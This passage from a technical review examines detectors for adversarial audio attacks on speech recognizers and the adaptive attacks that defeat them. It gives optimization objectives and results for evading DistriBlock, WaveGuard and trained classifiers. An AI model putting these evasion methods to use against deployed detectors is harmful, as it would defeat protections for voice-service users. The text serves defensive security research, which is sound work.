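Pizarro and colleagues consider this less serious because untargeted attacks are less dangerous and add enough noise for people to notice. The second reason is doubtful for PGD. On the English LSTM recognizer, its average signal-to-noise ratio over short segments was 15.1 decibels, about the same as the targeted attack's 14.9.

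### Pulling the score toward the benign mean

An attacker who knows about DistriBlock can compute its scores and include them in the attack. Pizarro and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the usual attack loss ℓ:

minimize (1 − α) · ℓ + α · | *s̄* − *s*(*x* + δ) |

Here *s*(*x* + δ) is the score of the altered recording, *s̄* is the average score of benign recordings, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the altered recording's score equals *s̄*. To evade a vote over several scores, the attack adds up their penalties. To evade the neural network, it penalizes any output other than "certainly benign".

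This defeated all the detectors. Their average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%, and the recognizers still output the target almost every time. The AUROC of the Gaussian detector fell to between 0.25 and 0.43. An AUROC below 0.5 is expected because the penalty puts the attack closer to the benign average than most real recordings are.

The attack also became much louder. Its segmental signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 15 to 32 decibels for the ordinary attack to between −12 and 4 decibels. At 0 decibels, the perturbation is about as strong as the speech. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that people would easily notice the perturbation.

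Listeners would probably hear the perturbation in the adaptive adversarial examples, but they might not find it suspicious. On the English and Italian recognizers, these examples were about as noisy as the benign recordings with added background noise, which had signal-to-noise ratios of −4 to 5 decibels. In a kitchen or car, people may take such a perturbation for ordinary noise, and a service that transcribes stored recordings may have no listener.

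The loudness also depends on how the attacker formulates the penalty. Pizarro and colleagues tried six variants, and the table below includes the ordinary attack for comparison. The first adaptive row is the main experiment, repeated with the best score for each recognizer.

| Goal added to the attack | AUROC of the Gaussian detector | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 0.95–1.00 | 15 to 32 dB |
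| Average score, with loud perturbations allowed | 0.25–0.43 | −13 to 3 dB |
| Average score, with more pressure to stay quiet | 0.85–1.00 | 15 to 32 dB |
| Average score, with a growing penalty | 0.47–0.98 | 7 to 16 dB |
| Average values of two scores at once | 0.44–0.87 | 14 to 28 dB |
| Same changes between steps as in the host audio | 0.96–1.00 | 15 to 30 dB |
| Same output distributions as for the host audio | 0.76–1.00 | 15 to 28 dB |

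The last variant was unlikely to work because its two goals conflict. If the recognizer gave the same output distributions for the altered recording as for the host audio, it would transcribe the speaker's words instead of the target transcript.

The variant with two scores is the most worrying for a defender. It aimed at the mean of the medians and the mean KLD together, and on three of the seven recognizers it brought the detector close to chance with little extra noise:

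| Recognizer | AUROC | Ratio, ordinary attack | Ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 0.52 | 22.2 dB | 21.9 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 0.44 | 20.6 dB | 17.6 dB |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 0.53 | 31.9 dB | 27.6 dB |

On the other four recognizers, the AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Pizarro and colleagues conclude from their experiments that adaptive attacks are either still detectable or very noisy. That does not hold for the three recognizers in this table, at least with a detector that uses a single Gaussian. The neural network or a vote among other scores might still catch these examples, but the researchers do not report testing either.

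### Filtering the audio and transcribing it again

To counter the loud adaptive attacks, Pizarro and colleagues proposed a second check. The system filters the recording, transcribes it again and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. One filter removes frequencies above 7,000 hertz, where speech carries little information. The other, a noise-reduction program, estimates the noise level in each frequency band and suppresses sound below it. Removing much of the perturbation should change the transcript of an attack, while the transcript of ordinary speech should stay nearly the same.

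DistriBlock created separate adaptive examples for each detector. In the table, each range for the filter check gives the result with word error rates first, then the result with character error rates.

| Detector under attack | Its own accuracy | Filter check, clean benign speech | Filter check, noisy benign speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 45.4% | 92.4–93.1% | 90.4–91.0% |
| Vote of three | 49.9% | 92.1–93.4% | 90.2–91.3% |
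| Vote of seven | 50.9% | 87.9–90.4% | 85.9–88.2% |
| Vote of nine | 60.5% | 87.6–90.0% | 85.7–87.9% |
| Neural network | 54.1% | 96.6–97.2% | 94.6–95.1% |

The check worked least well on the Mandarin Transformer, where accuracy on clean speech was between 71% and 89%. It also requires transcribing every recording a second time, so the combined system loses much of DistriBlock's speed advantage.

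All six variants targeted only the recognizer and the statistics of its output, not the filter. The accuracies of roughly 88% to 97% therefore apply to an attacker who knows about DistriBlock but not the filter. In Abdullah and colleagues' terms, the filter meets the minimum standard for a defense, but the experiments don't establish whether it meets the strong one.

Results would probably be worse against an attacker who knows about both. Pizarro and colleagues warn that low-pass filters and similar changes to the audio become less effective once attackers include them in the optimization. Jayashankar and colleagues had already made targeted examples for DeepSpeech that survived noise reduction.

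*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* is a recent example of how much such results can depend on the attack. Neural codecs compress audio into a limited set of stored patterns and reconstruct it. Against an untargeted attack that ignored the codec, passing the audio through a codec lowered Whisper's word error rate from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%. Moderate compression seemed to work best, but the advantage largely disappeared when the attack took the codec's pattern matching into account. Testing with a cruder adaptive attack had made the defense look stronger than it was.

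It is also unclear whether an attack could defeat the whole system, since it would have to produce the target, keep the scores normal and survive the filter. Each requirement may call for more noise, which gives the noise-reduction program more to remove. Jayashankar and colleagues gave up on an attack that had to survive both noise reduction and dropout. The DistriBlock paper reports no results for the filter on the quieter examples from the two-score variant. The filter might still work on them, since noise reduction can also destroy ordinary quiet attacks.

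### Tests on Whisper and combined detectors

Pizarro and colleagues published the final version of DistriBlock in 2024, without tests on Whisper. Their 2026 study of numerical precision tests it on three Whisper models trained at different precisions. With mean entropy as its score, DistriBlock had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.99 and 0.95 on targeted attacks. Comparing partial and full transcripts gave AUROCs of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.96, slightly better on two of the three models, but this method failed on recordings of one or two words, which the researchers had to leave out.

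The same study combined output statistics with the comparison of transcripts at three precisions. One combined detector uses the mean entropy together with the disagreement between the transcripts. Another uses the mean entropy at each precision. Both fit a Gaussian in several dimensions, which also captures how the scores normally vary together. The researchers tested them on three German CTC recognizers, first with ordinary attacks and then with adaptive attacks on each detector:

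| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript disagreement | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17 to 19 dB |
| Mean entropy (DistriBlock) | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 15 dB |
| Mean entropy and disagreement | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8 to 10 dB |
| Mean entropy at three precisions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −1 to 4 dB |

The ordinary attacks had ratios of 19 to 20 decibels, so weakening DistriBlock took only about 4 or 5 decibels of extra noise. In the earlier study, the main adaptive attack on a German wav2vec 2.0 recognizer had a ratio of −12 decibels. The newer attack was far quieter and evaded the detector less completely, but it still left the detector with an AUROC of about 0.69, which is too low to be much use. This is further evidence that attackers need less noise than the loud examples of 2024 suggested.

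Attacks again needed louder noise to evade detectors that combined signals. Mean entropy at three precisions detected ordinary attacks no better than DistriBlock alone, but it took the most noise to evade, perhaps because the attack had to control the output distributions of three slightly different networks. No combination stayed reliable against an adaptive attack designed to evade it, and every adaptive example still produced its exact target transcription.

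These Whisper results concern attacks that make the model output a chosen sentence, but other attacks suppress part of the transcript. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, studied attacks that do this by making Whisper produce its end-of-text token too early, and found that a low-pass filter could be an effective defense. Output statistics may be less suited to detecting such attacks. If Whisper stops after one or two tokens, the detector has only one or two distributions to average, and a distribution with high probability on the end-of-text token would have low entropy.

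## Neural networks trained to classify perturbed audio

The detectors described so far all rely on the recognizer's output, either its transcripts or its probabilities. A learned classifier needs only the audio, so it is convenient for a company whose commercial recognition service returns only text. But the classifier is trained on examples of particular attacks, so it may miss an attack that leaves a different kind of trace in the audio.

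### A small convolutional network

*Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (Samizade, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presented one of the first detectors of this kind. Its input is a table of MFCCs, with one column of 40 coefficients for each frame of audio. The network requires a fixed input size, so every table has 698 columns, enough for the longest recording, and zeros fill the unused columns for shorter ones.

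Three convolutional layers process the table. The first slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across it. Each kernel covers two neighboring frames and two neighboring coefficients, multiplies the four values by its weights and adds the results. For example, a kernel with weights 1, −1, −1 and 1 gives 0 for the values 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, which change smoothly in both directions. If a perturbation raises the last value by 0.3, the kernel gives 0.3. Samizade and colleagues chose small kernels to make the network sensitive to small changes. The first two layers have 64 kernels each and the third has 32. After each layer, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small group. A layer of 128 units then combines the results, and two outputs give the probabilities that the recording is benign or adversarial.

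The researchers created two datasets. For the white-box dataset, they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, using 300 Common Voice recordings one to seven seconds long. They attacked each recording with a short, a medium and a long target sentence, which gave 900 adversarial examples, and added 900 other recordings as benign examples.

The black-box dataset contains 1,800 adversarial examples and 1,800 benign recordings. The adversarial examples were made with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack on a keyword spotter, a small network that recognizes single words. The attack started from 20 recordings of each of ten command words and altered each recording so that the network classified it as each of the other nine words in turn.

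Three quarters of each dataset was used for training and the rest for testing, with all versions of an attacked recording kept in the same part. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.31% ± 0.64 |
| White-box | Black-box | 82.07% ± 1.52 |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.76% ± 1.93 |
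| Black-box | Black-box | 98.42% ± 0.86 |
| Both | White-box | 95.53% ± 1.78 |
| Both | Black-box | 96.41% ± 1.05 |

The classifier is very accurate on the attack it was trained on. When it is trained on one attack and tested on the other, it is much less accurate in one direction and no better than guessing in the reverse. A classifier trained on both attacks can detect both, but it makes about six times as many errors on white-box attacks as one trained only on those attacks.

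If missed attacks and false alarms were equally common in these tests, and one recording in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 70 would be real at the best accuracy and about one in 2,200 at 82.07%.

### Traces of the method and traces of the sentence

Samizade and colleagues were slightly surprised that white-box attacks were easier to detect than black-box ones, because white-box perturbations are much quieter. They put an attacked recording's similarity to its original at 99% for the white-box attack and 85% for the black-box one. Their explanation is that the white-box perturbation has a distinctive pattern, while the louder black-box perturbation looks more like ordinary background noise, which benign recordings also contain.

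This is plausible, because a network trained on labelled examples can learn to recognize a pattern at almost any volume. But the difference is under one percentage point, and the confidence intervals overlap. The white-box recordings are also up to seven times as long as the black-box ones, so the network has more audio in which to find a trace.

The target sentence had little effect on detection. A classifier trained on white-box examples with two of the three target sentences was between 99.26% and 99.82% accurate on examples with the third, as good as when it had trained on all three. A new sentence changes what the perturbation has to achieve, but the optimization, the recognizer and the settings stay the same, and these probably determine most of the perturbation's pattern. A different attack method changes that pattern, because a genetic search relies on random changes and a gradient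 attack on calculated ones.

Accuracy depended slightly on how much the attack had to change. It was 98.4% to 98.7% when the recording and the target sentence were of similar length, and 99.2% to 100% otherwise. In the black-box dataset, accuracy was lower when the spoken word and the target word sounded alike. This weakness is more serious in MVP-EARS.

The failure on unseen attacks may be partly due to differences between the two datasets other than the attack method. One contains sentences that volunteers recorded for Common Voice, and the other contains one-second recordings of single words from Google's Speech Commands. The attacked models also differ, since DeepSpeech transcribes sentences and the keyword spotter only picks a word from a short list.

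A one-second recording fills only about a seventh of the input table, and the rest is zeros. A network trained on the black-box dataset has only ever received zeros in that part of the table, and it might fail on a seven-second recording for that reason alone. The white-box dataset includes some recordings of one to two seconds, which may be why networks trained on it did better when tested on the black-box dataset. To isolate the effect of the attack method, the researchers would have had to run both attacks on the same recordings and against the same recognizer.

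### Higher frequencies

Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, returned to these datasets with different features. They had noticed that attacks stand out at high frequencies, where speech has little energy. MFCCs describe this range only coarsely, because they space their filters evenly on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

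mel(*f*) = 1125 · ln(1 + *f*/700)

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. The recordings contain frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. On the mel scale, the upper half of that range gets only about a quarter of the filters. Nielsen and Tan reversed the order of the filters, so that the upper half gets about three quarters of them, and called the result inverse MFCCs. They also tried evenly spaced filters and gammatone filters, another imitation of the ear, in normal and inverse versions.

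The network was nearly the same as before, but it classified each recording in separate blocks of about half a second. This removed the difference in length between the datasets. The table gives the AUROC for three of the five features, averaged over five runs.

| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | MFCCs | Evenly spaced filters | Inverse MFCCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
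| White-box | Black-box | 0.576 | 0.692 | 0.946 |
| Black-box | White-box | 0.527 | 0.625 | 0.672 |
| Black-box | Black-box | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Both | White-box | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| Both | Black-box | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.990 |

Inverse MFCCs improve detection slightly on familiar attacks and greatly when a detector trained on white-box attacks is tested on black-box ones. The speech dataset and the victim model also change in that test, so these differences alone don't prevent a detector from generalizing. Detectors trained on black-box attacks perform poorly on white-box ones with every feature. Perhaps a classifier trained on the faint traces of white-box attacks also detects the louder noise of black-box attacks, while one trained on the louder noise misses the fainter traces.

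Two results conflict with the earlier study. Black-box attacks were easier to detect than white-box attacks, which Nielsen and Tan attribute to the black-box perturbations being more audible. This weakens the earlier explanation that black-box perturbations are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary noise, and suggests that white-box attacks were easier to detect in 2019 partly because the recordings were longer. Also, when the network was trained on MFCCs from white-box attacks and tested on black-box attacks, it scored barely above chance, whereas the earlier network had 82% accuracy. The new network used 20 coefficients instead of 40 and much shorter pieces of audio, and either change could be responsible. A detector's performance on unseen attacks seems to depend heavily on such design choices, even when its performance on familiar attacks hardly changes.

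Nielsen and Tan also separated speech from the pauses in the white-box recordings. With inverse MFCCs, the AUROC was 0.993 for a detector trained and tested on pauses and 0.944 for one trained and tested on speech. Even a detector trained only on speech did better on pauses (0.987). The perturbation is easier to detect where no voice covers it. Psychoacoustic attacks could therefore be harder to detect, because they leave less of the perturbation in the pauses. Neither study tested such an attack.

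### Background noise

To simulate everyday conditions, Nielsen and Tan added six kinds of noise to both the benign and the attacked recordings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. Inverse gammatone features did best overall, with an AUROC of 0.981 without added noise.

| Noise | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.816 |
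| City square | 0.969 | 0.906 | 0.682 |
| Artificial noise with the spectrum of speech | 0.968 | 0.926 | 0.747 |
| Babble of voices | 0.955 | 0.901 | 0.687 |
| Cafeteria | 0.900 | 0.735 | 0.513 |
| Kitchen | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.502 |

Kitchen noise reduced performance the most because its energy is spread more evenly across frequencies, so it also covers the high ones. Evenly spaced filters worked better with this noise, scoring 0.876 at 20 decibels.

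These scores are optimistic because each detector was tested on the same kind and level of noise it was trained on. Detectors trained on clean recordings averaged only 0.68 to 0.75 across all the noisy recordings, depending on the features. Training on a variety of noise helped. A detector trained on the five other kinds of noise scored 0.954 on babble at 20 decibels, almost the same as one trained on babble.

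In another respect, the results may be too pessimistic. Nielsen and Tan added the noise after computing the attacks and did not check whether DeepSpeech still output the target transcripts. Faint noise stops Carlini and Wagner's quietest perturbations from working, so many of the attacks that the detector missed at 0 decibels may have already failed. Counting only the attacks that still worked would show how much protection the detector loses.

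### Training on benign recordings only

Other studies also found that learned detectors have trouble with new attack methods. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to identify which attack had produced a recording. The networks were up to 90% accurate on common attacks, and what they had learned from attacks on speaker identification also helped them classify attacks on speech recognition. But they did not generalize well to attack algorithms missing from their training. In detecting unknown attacks, they had an equal error rate of about 19%. (This is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common.)

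*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier classifier for speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The classifier worked on new settings of a familiar attack but performed poorly on new perturbation methods. DistriBlock's small neural network did better on an unseen psychoacoustic attack, but its input is the recognizer's output probabilities rather than the audio.

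One way to avoid the problem is to train only on benign recordings, as the digit study also did. Two detectors trained this way use the recognizer's internals, so they need more access to the recognizer than a classifier that works on the audio alone.

In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020), Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues look for unusual activations, the values that a recognizer's units produce while it processes a recording. Their detector has no network to train and needs only clean recordings for comparison, 800 for DeepSpeech and 300 for Lingvo. For each unit, it computes a p-value, the share of clean recordings that activate the unit at least as strongly as the new one does. It then searches for the most suspicious group of units. A group of *k* units scores *k* · ln(1/α), where α is the largest p-value in the group, so ten units with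 p-values up to 0.01 score 46, while 20 units with p-values up to 0.2 score 32. On the Carlini and Wagner attack against DeepSpeech, the AUROC was 0.973 for Common Voice and 0.982 for LibriSpeech. These scores come from the best of four layers, which was the same for both collections, but the researchers needed adversarial examples to identify it. Another layer had an AUROC of 0.038 on LibriSpeech, so attacked recordings nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones. On Lingvo, with Qin and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack, the best layer reached only 0.755. Both the recognizer and the attack had changed, so either could be the reason.

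Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, use the decision boundary around a recording, meaning how far the audio can change before the transcript does. Their detector alters the recording slightly, moving forward and backward along the gradient of the loss and along a random direction at right angles to it. For each of the four altered versions, it measures the change in the loss and in the transcript, which gives eight numbers. It flags outliers using a Gaussian fitted to these numbers for benign LibriSpeech recordings. Training therefore requires no adversarial examples, but the detector needs the recognizer's gradients and several extra transcriptions. It caught all 150 targeted examples for DeepSpeech and all 150 for DeepSpeech2, a later design. It caught 80% and 86%, respectively, of the examples from a slower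 untargeted attack, but only 57% and 22% of those from a single-step attack. The benign recordings, a third of which had added noise, raised false alarms about 4% to 5% of the time. Zong and colleagues note that their overall accuracies of 87% and 82% are higher than the earlier network's 82% and 49% on unseen attacks, but concede that the comparison may be unfair. It is also hard to interpret because they tested different recognizers and included untargeted attacks.

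Neither detector is trained on a particular attack, but both may still miss some kinds. The decision boundary detector works well on targeted attacks because small changes to the audio easily destroy the target transcript. A recording altered by a crude untargeted attack seems to be more stable under such changes, more like ordinary noisy speech.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) examined the 12 Transformer layers of the smaller versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, two self-supervised speech networks. Each layer represents a short slice of audio as a point in a 768-dimensional space. The points for clean speech occupy only a small part of this space, and the researchers expected perturbations to push them into less orderly regions.

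They measured this with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates in how many directions the points around a given point spread out:

LID = −1 / [ 1/(*k* − 1) · Σ from *i* = 1 to *k* − 1 of ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ) ]

Here *r*ᵢ is the distance to the *i*th nearest neighbor, and *k* is the number of neighbors considered. If the three nearest neighbors are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the LID is about 1, as for points along a line. If they are at 3.2, 3.6 and 4, it is about 6. In higher dimensions, more of the space around a point is far from it, so most of its *k* neighbors are nearly as far away as the farthest.

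A logistic regression classifier took the average LID of each layer as input and classified recordings as attacked or as containing ordinary noise at the same level. The attacks were untargeted. One type was designed to make the correct transcript unlikely, and the other to distort the network's final layer as much as possible. The table gives the range over both networks and both types of attack.

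| Speech relative to the perturbation | AUROC | Benign recordings flagged when 95% of attacks are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10 dB | 0.97–1.00 | 1–15% |
| 20 dB | 0.85–1.00 | 0–48% |
| 30 dB | 0.80–1.00 | 0–62% |
| 40 dB | 0.78–0.98 | 11–69% |

The poor results at 30 and 40 decibels matter less than they seem to, because few of those attacks raised the word error rate substantially. At 30 decibels, at most 18% did.

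Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues conclude that the attack on the final layer is the easier of the two attacks to detect in WavLM but the harder in wav2vec 2.0. This reversal may be a labelling error. The success rates reported for the two attacks on wav2vec 2.0 don't fit the word error rates given elsewhere in the paper, but they would fit if the columns for the two attacks had been swapped by mistake. In that case, the attack on the final layer would be easier to detect in both networks.

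The detector needs no transcript, but it needs examples of attacks for training. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each network, type of attack and noise level, and tested each one on new recordings of the same kind. A real detector would not know in advance which attack to expect or how loud it will be. Like the 99.31% and 98.42% that Samizade and colleagues reported for familiar attacks, these results don't show how well the classifier would do on unfamiliar ones.

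*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector, TRAIT, only on benign inputs. TRAIT uses copies of a network saved at different stages of its training. It treats the finished network's answer as correct and computes each earlier copy's loss against it. These losses form a curve that shows how the network arrived at that answer. A Fourier transform brings out the fluctuations in the curve, and a one-class network flags curves that differ from those of benign inputs. The earlier copies work somewhat like auxiliary recognizers, since a perturbation computed for the finished network may affect them differently.

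TRAIT caught more than 97% of attacks while wrongly rejecting 1% of benign inputs, across 12 attacks on images, text and audio. This is the best result on unseen attacks among the learned detectors discussed here, but the audio tests used classifiers that assign one label to a recording, and Gao and colleagues tested only classification and regression, not transcription. A company would also need the saved copies, which it may not have if it downloaded a finished recognizer.

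Wang and colleagues' experiments show what can go wrong with training on benign recordings. Their detector for speaker verification uses features from wav2vec 2.0, learns the smallest sphere that contains most of the benign speech, and flags any recording that falls outside it. They tested it on about 547,000 adversarial examples, many of them played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. The table shows the basic detector, trained on audiobook readings, and the improved version.

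| Detector | Equal error rate | False alarms on audiobooks | False alarms on YouTube speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic one-class detector | 37.4% | 8.0% | 65.7% |
| Improved detector | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% |

The basic detector flagged two thirds of the benign YouTube recordings, which contain background noise and other voices. It had learned what audiobooks sound like, so it flagged other benign speech as adversarial. Training it on both audiobooks and YouTube recordings still left an equal error rate of 30.7%. The improved detector uses a separate sphere for each layer of wav2vec 2.0 and adjusts its features so that benign speech from the two collections looks similar. This adjustment required benign YouTube recordings, so YouTube speech was no longer new to the detector, but it still flagged about one in five such recordings.

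Because attacks are rare, a detector that wrongly flags unfamiliar benign speech can be less useful than one that misses an unfamiliar attack. Benign recordings are easy to collect, so a company could retrain the detector on speech from its own users. Wang and colleagues' results on attacks are also narrower than the size of the dataset suggests, because all four attack methods were variants of PGD. The researchers leave tests on other types of attack to future work.

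## Attacks optimized against the recognizer and the detector together

Most of the high detection rates for audio come from tests in which the attack only had to fool the recognizer. An attacker who expects a detector can make one optimization serve both purposes:

minimize ℓ(*x* + δ, *t*) + λ · *D*(*x* + δ) + *c* · ‖δ‖²

The first term is the loss on the target transcript and the last is a penalty on loudness, as in an ordinary targeted attack. *D* measures how strongly the detector flags the altered recording as adversarial. The constant λ sets the weight on evading the detector, and *c* sets the weight on the loudness penalty.

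What *D* stands for depends on the detector:

- Against transcript comparison, it is the sum of the auxiliary recognizers' own losses on the target transcript.
- Against an uncertainty score, it is the distance between the recording's score and the usual score of benign speech, as in the adaptive attack on DistriBlock. If the uncertainty comes from dropout, the attacker can instead demand the target from many random versions of the network, as the dropout-robust attack on DeepSpeech did.
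- Against a trained classifier, it is the score that the classifier gives to "adversarial".

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) gives nearly the same formula for speaker verification, where a synthetic voice has to pass as a particular person and get past a network trained to detect fake speech.

### Why comparing texts is no barrier

Gradient attacks need a quantity that changes smoothly with the audio, and the similarity of two transcripts does not. A tiny change to the recording usually leaves both transcripts the same, so their similarity stays constant and then jumps when a letter changes. MVP-EARS might seem protected because it compares finished transcripts. Zeng and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on it must make the transcripts similar, which they considered hard to achieve. They contrast it with an image detector that compares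 the output probabilities of two networks, which an attacker could push toward each other.

The condition is correct, but the attacker can meet it without a gradient for the comparison. The transcripts agree whenever every recognizer outputs the target, so the attacker can ignore the comparison and lower each recognizer's loss on the target, which does have a gradient. The transcripts don't have to match exactly either, because the detector must tolerate ordinary recognition errors. On plain text, "open the door" and "open the dor" have a Jaro-Winkler similarity of about 0.98, well above the thresholds of MVP-EARS.

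Olivier and colleagues attacked wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together and showed that one quiet perturbation can fool at least this pair of recognizers at once.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of image detectors, separates three cases of attacker knowledge that also apply to audio.

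An attacker may not know about the detector, or may ignore it. The high accuracies of MVP-EARS and of the network that Samizade and colleagues trained were both measured against attacks of this kind. A detector that fails to catch these attacks will also fail against better-informed attackers, but catching them shows little beyond an ability to detect attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

An attacker with full knowledge has the parameters of both the recognizer and the detector, and can compute gradients for every term of the joint objective. This is the hardest case for the defender, so if a well-designed attack fails here, attackers who know less should fail too.

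An intermediate attacker knows what kind of detector is running but can't inspect it. If the detector compares transcripts, its auxiliary recognizers are hidden, so the attacker has no losses to put into *D* and must hope that an example computed on other models transfers. Whether an attacker can inspect such a detector depends on which recognizers it uses. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 is open to anyone, while Google and Amazon keep their recognizers private.

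### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors on handwritten digits and small color pictures. Six did much worse than previously believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against attacks optimized to fool the classifier and the detector together, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

The table shows how far the average attacked image had to move from the original, measured as the Euclidean distance between them.

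| Detector | Images | Distance without detector | Distance with joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate trained classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Trained classifier on an inner layer | Color pictures | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman and colleagues' feature measure | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Feinman and colleagues' dropout variance | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
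| Feinman and colleagues' dropout variance | Color pictures | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The trained classifiers performed worst. On images of digits, the first two caught at least 98% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but the joint attack always succeeded with about 10% more distortion. In audio, a 10% increase in amplitude is less than 1 decibel. Hiding the extra-class detector's parameters barely helped. The attacker trained a copy on different images and designed the attack against the copy. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than it needed without a detector.

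This suggests that the network of Samizade and colleagues, also a trained classifier, may be vulnerable too. They published their code and datasets, so anyone can train a similar copy. An attack built on the copy might also fool the original, because a detector gives a single label to a whole recording, and nearly every attack in Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues' digit experiments transferred between copies of a network with that kind of output. However, an audio attacker must also control a whole transcribed sentence, which could make joint attacks harder than they are for images.

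The dropout-based detector was harder to defeat. When Carlini and Wagner added the uncertainty score to their objective, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They attributed this to an objective that was hard to optimize, and replaced it with one that required many random versions of the network to choose the target class. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. The measured robustness of DistriBlock also depended on the attack. Of six adaptive attacks, some left the detector almost intact and others made it useless.

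Evading dropout also took more distortion, about five times as much on color pictures. That would be 14 decibels in audio, although the changes to the pictures were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. An example that works on every random version of a network is almost as hard to make as one that transfers to an unknown network. They suggested that random detectors might succeed if someone could stop examples from transferring between networks.

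Older speech recognizers came close to meeting that condition, because targeted attacks did not transfer even between copies of DeepSpeech. This may partly explain why Jayashankar and colleagues could not attack DeepSpeech through heavier dropout. If so, the protection should be weaker for recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, where targeted attacks transfer.

### Joint attacks on audio detectors

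In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses. The only one for speech was Yang and colleagues' method, which compares partial and full transcripts. The joint attack made the recognizer transcribe the full recording as the target phrase and the opening part as the beginning of that phrase. It fooled both the recognizer and the detector every time, even when the detector cut the recording at a random point. The median peak of the perturbation rose by about 1 decibel, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps.

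Yang and colleagues had tried adaptive attacks, including one that looked almost the same as the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, and their detector had resisted them. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in that earlier attack because it sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness. An attacker who can add any amount of noise should eventually succeed, if only by drowning out the original. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't find the cause because the code for the earlier attack wasn't public. The same check applies to any claim that a detector resists adaptive attacks. If the attack still fails when loudness is unlimited, the attack is probably flawed.

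Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) came closer to a joint attack on transcript comparison in *WaveGuard*. Their detector transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after altering the audio, and flags it if the character error rate between the two transcripts is too high. They tried five alterations. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the sample values, and filtering out very low and high frequencies. The other two rebuild the audio from a compact description of the speech, one using the energy in each mel frequency band and the other using linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the speaker's vocal tract.

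The detector's AUROC against the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack was 0.99 or 1.00 with every alteration. The researchers then attacked DeepSpeech and the detector together on 100 Common Voice clips, requiring DeepSpeech to transcribe both versions of the audio as the target. In the table, loudness is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech. Without a detector, the attack needed a perturbation loudness of −45.3 decibels.

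| Alteration | Loudness of the joint attack | Altered copy gives the exact target | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounded sample values | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel bands | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel bands | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel bands | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |
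| LPC | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |

The simple alterations gave little protection, and attacks could get past the filter with a penalty of only about 1 decibel. DistriBlock's second check uses other filters but may be just as easy to evade. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the two transcripts of an attack usually agreed more closely than the two transcripts of ordinary speech.

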